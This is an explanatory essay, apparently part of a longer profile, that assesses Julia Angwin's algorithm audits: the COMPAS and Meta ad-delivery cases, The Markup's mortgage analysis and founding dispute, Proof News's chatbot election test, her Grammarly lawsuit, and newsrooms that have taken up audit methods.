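If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60 percent of views go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. While an ad runs, the system raises or lowers its bids for particular users to bring each group's share of views closer to its share of the eligible audience. The settlement required a racial variance of no more than 10 percent for 81 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

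In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by running the same ad with and without it. In all 18 pairs, racial variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system, which was bound to make those ads look closer to the target.

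Their findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad, both demographic groups saw less of it. When the researchers split the budget equally among groups and ran separate campaigns, the ads generally reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, so fairer delivery did not have to reduce reach.

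The settlement also had loopholes. It measured balance by views rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but Imana and colleagues found that variance for those ads was still above 10 percent, close to the level without the system.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to Angwin. Researchers had audited online advertising before 2016, and Imana and colleagues credit civil-rights audits, academic work and journalism with showing that change was necessary. But her tests came before the lawsuits and gave the later audits a specific failure to build on.

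### Did the field ask the wrong question?

Narayanan thinks this research, though extensive, has done little to prevent harm from automated decisions. He helped build the field and co-wrote one of its textbooks, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, an experience he calls "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". His main example of what went wrong is "Machine Bias". The reporting, the research that followed and the advocacy all focused on the difference between Black and white defendants. He asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no difference.

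Holding people before trial because of a predicted crime is arguably unjust whatever their race, since it treats them as hazards rather than as people responsible for their choices. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a risk score. Risk tools may also help a failing system avoid deeper reform. Narayanan accepts that many scholars study these objections, but argues that comparisons between groups came to dominate the field and spread from criminal justice to hiring, education and welfare.

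Narayanan's strongest case is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. Reporters who tested one program that scores video interviews found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score considerably. A tool like that could treat every race equally and still be worthless. Narayanan calls fairness fixes in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself distracts from a hiring process that doesn't work.

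The "category error" in his title is treating fairness as a property of an algorithm rather than of the whole institution that uses it. In Kentucky, risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, but Megan Stevenson traced this to geography in a 2018 study. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities, while within a county both races gained about equally. An audit of the score alone would have missed this difference between judges.

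He also explains why the narrower question was attractive. It gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and lawyers new puzzles under existing statutes. Journalists could make a strong public case with it, because readers see the wrong in discrimination more readily than in a missing right of appeal. Companies found it less threatening than demands for systemic reform.

However, Narayanan credits the movement with bringing the idea that algorithms can be biased from the fringe to near consensus within a few years. Sustained public pressure also led some organizations to act. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that disadvantaged women, police in England changed a risk tool that flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods, and Meta built its variance system. Narayanan still considers equal error rates a meaningful diagnostic that can reveal a discriminatory system, but he thinks designers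 should never treat them as a target.

Defenders of fairness research can answer parts of this criticism. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues argued in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020) that computing can draw fresh attention to old injustices, and a disparity is often easier to demonstrate in software than in the scattered decisions of many officials. Fairness researchers have also long recognized the need for appeals and oversight. Narayanan concedes both points but says that getting institutions to provide appeals, which require money and staff, has proved much harder than getting them to correct a statistical gap.

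Another defence of focusing on discrimination is that critics can use the law against it. Discrimination in housing ads is illegal, so a racial disparity gave Facebook's critics a way to force a change, whereas selling an employer a useless personality test is usually legal. But Narayanan argues that a movement that follows existing law will neglect harms the law doesn't cover. The advertising case supports both views, since the settlement changed Meta's system, but Imana and colleagues found that it often did so by showing the ads to fewer people.

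Narayanan's criticism applies more to the research than to Angwin's article. "Machine Bias" also covered the violent-crime score's poor accuracy, the secrecy of the formula, and how rarely defendants had a chance to challenge their scores. These are the questions about validity and appeal that he wants asked. But the article's summary line was about race, and race was the easiest question to study with its dataset.

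### COMPAS after the article

The investigation had much less effect on COMPAS itself than on scholarship. In late 2016, Broward County officials told ProPublica that neither the investigation nor the research that followed had led them to change how they used the scores.

In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's analysis but allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. It required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

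The program has stayed in use, and Han and colleagues describe courts and supervision agencies as acting directly on its assessments. The effect of those assessments on jail populations or racial disparities is less certain. Bao and colleagues found little conclusive research on the long-term effects of any risk tool, partly because places use the tools so differently. Many judges disregard the tools' recommendations, even where the stated aim is to jail fewer people, and some studies suggest that judges depart from them more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

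## Are her audits journalism or advocacy, and who has taken up the method?

In April 2018 Angwin left ProPublica with Jeff Larson, her reporting partner on "Machine Bias", to build The Markup, a newsroom that would test technology full time. They recruited Sue Gardner, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, as a third founder and raised $23 million, including $20 million from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. In their founding statement, reprinted in *Watch out, algorithms* (Schmidt, 2018), they promised journalism "guided by the scientific method" and said they would "raise the cost of bad behavior and spur reforms". Readers can therefore quote the statement to support calling her work either science or campaigning.

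Angwin told Schmidt that objectivity was "a false god" that had led reporters to treat unequal claims as equal. She wanted them to state a hypothesis, collect evidence for and against it, and describe the limits of that evidence. She said reporters in the newsrooms she knew formed a view from anecdotes and then ordered data "like it's a hamburger". The Markup would assign programmers to stories from the start and consult outside experts because, she said, "we are just amateurs" at statistics.

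By its launch in February 2020, The Markup had turned this method into three steps, described in Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020). Reporters build a dataset to test a hypothesis, invite experts and the company under investigation to find mistakes, and then publish their methods, usually with the data and code. For its first investigation, The Markup gave the insurer Allstate the code behind its finding that a pricing algorithm produced a "suckers list" of big-spending customers in Maryland. Allstate raised no specific objection to the statistics.

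These steps make errors easier to find, but they don't require the newsroom to publish tests that find no harm. Readers can check a published result, but they may not know how many other hypotheses failed.

### The 2019 dispute

Before The Markup had published an article, its founders fell out over whether it was becoming an advocacy group, which Angwin opposed. She wrote to Newmark that Gardner wanted the newsroom to be a "cause" rather than a "publication". The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019) includes the letter, in which Angwin also said Gardner gave job candidates higher ratings for more negative views of tech companies and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". In March 2019 Gardner asked her to give up the editorship and write opinion columns, and she refused. On 22 April Gardner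 dismissed her by email, and Larson became editor.

Gardner and Larson denied that the mission had changed, and Larson quoted the founding promise to "spur reforms" as evidence. In CJR's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), Gardner complained mostly about management. She said Angwin had hired only three of the seven people due by December, travelled too much, and left decisions about design, technology and revenue to Larson. Angwin conceded that meetings were "not my favorite thing", but denied refusing performance reviews and said Gardner had never given her constructive feedback.

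Gardner showed CJR the hiring spreadsheet, which she said also covered candidates' work history and experience. She said she asked about their attitude to the industry because too much tech reporting repeated press releases, and that the Facebook headline came up in a discussion about being direct.

The spreadsheet supports Angwin's claim that candidates' views were part of the assessment, but preferring sceptical reporters is different from planning a campaign. Angwin herself said the two of them might have reached a compromise on "this advocacy or neutrality question".

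Five of the seven editorial staff resigned in protest, and more than 145 journalists and researchers signed a letter supporting her. This is good evidence that colleagues trusted her as an editor, though it doesn't show what Gardner intended. The funders said they would reassess their support. In August Angwin returned as editor-in-chief, with the media lawyer Nabiha Syed as president and without Gardner or Larson. In The Markup's announcement, *Julia Angwin Back as Editor-in-Chief* (2019), she said the newsroom would "bring facts to this emotional debate". The announcement did not repeat the promise to spur reforms.

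### Mortgage denials by race

The reporter Emmanuel Martinez did most of the work on The Markup's analysis of mortgage lending, published in August 2021. Lauren Kirchner, who had worked on "Machine Bias", reported the story with him. Angwin was their editor-in-chief and later defended the findings in public.

In 2018, at another newsroom, Martinez reported racial gaps in mortgage denials that remained after he adjusted for nine factors. The lending industry replied that he lacked three important ones: the applicant's debts relative to income, the share of the property's value the applicant was borrowing, and the credit score. The government then began publishing the two ratios, but not the scores. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) added the ratios to test the lenders' hypothesis that the missing factors explained the gap.

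He limited the test to conventional loans, which the government does not insure, for people buying a home to live in. That left 2.4 million applications from 2019 that lenders had funded or denied. He used logistic regression to compare applicants of different races while holding 16 other variables fixed, including income, loan amount, property value and the two new ratios. Compared with similar white applicants, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants, 1.7 times for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants. Of 959 local areas, 128 had enough usable data for a meaningful model. In 89 of those, at least one group's odds of denial were 1.5 or more times those of similar white applicants.

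These figures are odds ratios, but Martinez presented them as how many times "as likely" a denial was, without converting them to ratios of probabilities as ProPublica had for COMPAS. If lenders deny 10 percent of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies that they deny about 17 percent of similar Black applicants, or 1.7 times the white rate. If they deny 50 percent of white applicants, the same odds ratio implies that they deny 64 percent of similar Black applicants, only 1.3 times the white rate.

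The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* objected that the analysis still lacked credit scores and credit histories. It also said the analysis was incomplete because it left out government-backed loans, which serve borrowers with lower scores and small down payments. According to CBS News, The Markup answered the second objection by noting that the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also separate government-backed loans from other loans in their research.

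In The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), Angwin agreed that the credit scores were missing and explained that lenders report them to the bureau, which removes them from the public files to protect privacy. She added that the bureau's own analysis had found higher denial rates for people of color at the same credit score. That finding supports her claim that a gap exists, but not the size of the gap Martinez reported.

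Studies with fuller data partly support both sides. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), the economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential files that included credit scores and underwriting algorithms' recommendations. They found that applicants' observed risk explained most of the denial gap in 2018 and 2019, leaving one to two percentage points unexplained. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also used creditworthiness data missing from earlier industry-wide files, and found that the gaps shrank but did not disappear when they accounted for these data. The Markup's ratio of 1.8 therefore probably overstates the disparity between applicants who were alike in everything a lender could see.

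Angwin was also mistaken when she wrote in her defence that none of the lenders had disputed the findings. Martinez's write-up records that individual lenders called the analysis incomplete, and The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021) says that the seven lenders it had named for wide disparities told the newsroom its findings did not accurately reflect their lending.

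The audit did help to prompt official action. The Markup's October 2021 article *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage Lending Industry* reports that Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, warned lenders they could face investigation if they did not examine their standards.

### Chatbots and election questions

Angwin was more directly involved in the test that launched Proof News in February 2024. She wrote *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* with Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study, and the journalist Rina Palta. Nelson's research lab was the academic partner.

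The team put 26 questions that voters might ask to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. More than 40 people, including election officials and AI experts, rated the 130 answers. They judged 51 percent inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. For example, none of the answers to a question about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas mentioned that state law bans campaign clothing at polling places. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with about a fifth of its answers rated inaccurate. The companies have since replaced all five models, so these scores don't describe their current ones.

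The team had reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. Meta called the results "meaningless" because they did not reflect what people would see in its consumer chatbot. It said it had put the same questions to that chatbot, and most answers sent users to official sources of election information. Google also distinguished its developer service from its consumer product.

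The objection is sound for consumer chatbots, since companies can add instructions, filters and search results that the API lacks. Proof News disclosed its use of APIs, and its results were relevant to any product built on the same APIs. But "Don't Trust AI" is a broader warning than the test could support. The test also used only one answer per model to each question, so it could not show how much a model's answers varied between attempts.

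### The charge against Angwin

Few named critics have called Angwin an advocate. The Mortgage Bankers Association came close when it accused The Markup of "pre-determined conclusions" and called the report "clearly biased in its premise", but it did not name her. Northpointe, like Flores and colleagues, had attacked ProPublica's statistics, not its journalists' politics. In her reply to the association, Angwin defended the data but did not address the accusation of predetermined conclusions.

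Angwin's general answer is that every reporter has views. "No one's heart is pure," she told Molloy in an interview in *We were already dissidents*, rejecting the idea that a reporter's pure heart makes the reporting pure. She said readers should ask whether the work is transparent and whether others can repeat it. Proof News therefore attaches an "ingredients label" to its stories that lists the sources, the conclusions and the remaining doubts.

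Calling an audit advocacy can mean that the reporter chose the subject out of concern, overstated the result, or changed the result to suit a cause. The evidence for each accusation is different.

Concern about harm clearly influences what Angwin investigates. The Markup's founders said they would reveal "the societal harms of technology", which implies they expected to find some. But medical researchers choose diseases for similar reasons, and their motives don't make their findings false. Choosing subjects this way can still give readers a distorted picture of technology as a whole, even if every published test is correct.

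The criticism of her framing has more support. The line below the "Machine Bias" headline, "And it's biased against blacks", presented one meaning of bias as if it were the only one. Angwin described the finding more carefully in a 2018 talk reported in *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account*, where she said the score was equally accurate for both races but wrong "in completely different ways". But in the same talk she repeated the 45 percent figure as if it applied to any Black and white defendants with the same record.

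The mortgage story had a similar problem. Its headline was "The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms", but Angwin acknowledged in her newsletter that the team could not see the decisions made by the underwriting algorithms of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage-finance companies. Martinez had measured the lenders' final decisions, and a disparity in those could come from the algorithms, from loan officers or from information missing from the public files.

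There is no comparable evidence that she or her colleagues altered a result. The error Barenstein found in the COMPAS data barely affected ProPublica's main comparison, and he could find it because ProPublica had published its files. Publishing the data makes deliberate manipulation much riskier, though it doesn't prove good faith.

### Her opinion writing and the Grammarly lawsuit

Outside her investigations, Angwin openly argues for policies. Her website describes her as a contributing Opinion writer for The New York Times. The headings of her newsletters, collected in *Updates from Julia*, include "We Need Platform Transparency" and "Breaking Up Google is Not Enough". In a May 2024 Times essay, she compared AI to a bad intern whose work was so unreliable that it was often easier to do the task yourself. She was judging the systems of the time, and newer ones have made that judgment outdated.

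In March 2026 she also sued Grammarly. On 9 March she had learned from Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer, that the writing assistant was offering paying users advice under her name. Its "Expert Review" feature generated comments "inspired by" well-known writers, none of whom, she alleges, had agreed to take part. One suggestion attributed to her would have replaced the opening of a news article with an invented anecdote about a patient named Laura. She called this deception in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026).

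Two days later she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she seeks to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, a group she says numbers at least in the hundreds. She relies on New York and California laws that restrict the commercial use of a person's name or identity, and claims that Superhuman unjustly profited.

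Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized for the feature but called the legal claims "without merit", according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026). He said the company had announced the feature's removal before Angwin sued and that few people had used it. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl. No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported since.

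The lawsuit is advocacy in the ordinary sense. Two days after filing it, Angwin published a Times essay calling for a federal right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Her lawyer, Peter Romer-Friedman, had earlier brought civil rights cases against tech companies based on her ProPublica reporting. If she reported on Superhuman now, she would have a direct conflict of interest. But the case is not a reason to discount the audits she finished years earlier, which should be judged on their data.

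### Newsrooms that audit algorithms

When she founded The Markup, Angwin hoped other newsrooms would copy its pairing of journalists with technologists, as they had copied FiveThirtyEight's statistical election coverage. Reporters were already using statistical tests for discrimination. In 1988, as Martinez notes, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that the city's lenders made five times as many loans in white neighborhoods as in Black neighborhoods with the same incomes. Martinez had also done his earlier mortgage analysis before he joined The Markup. Angwin's contribution was to make such testing a newsroom's main work and to apply it to software.

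Her influence is easiest to document through people who worked for her. Surya Mattu and Madeleine Varner followed her from ProPublica to The Markup. Leon Yin, The Markup's data science editor, later moved to Bloomberg. In 2024, he and two colleagues there found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ranked equally qualified job applicants differently when only the names on their résumés changed.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom based in the Netherlands, has had more access to the systems it tests than ProPublica had to COMPAS. For *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw to examine Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications for investigation. ProPublica had only scores and court records, but Amsterdam let the reporters examine versions of the model and data on its performance.

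The city had tried to build a fair system. When an early version wrongly flagged too many people who were not Dutch, its developers reweighted the training data to correct the disparity. In a live pilot, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it. The reporters examined both whom the model flagged and whether it worked, so their audit addresses part of Narayanan's complaint that fairness research neglects validity.

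The Pulitzer Center, a US nonprofit that funds journalism, supported the Amsterdam investigation. Since 2022 its AI Accountability Network has also paid reporters in many countries to investigate how governments and companies use algorithms.

Angwin probably influenced both cases, since "Machine Bias" was the best-known model for this kind of reporting, but similar methods don't prove that she did. Lighthouse's reporters could also draw on academic fairness research. They had a local reason to examine welfare algorithms too, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system.
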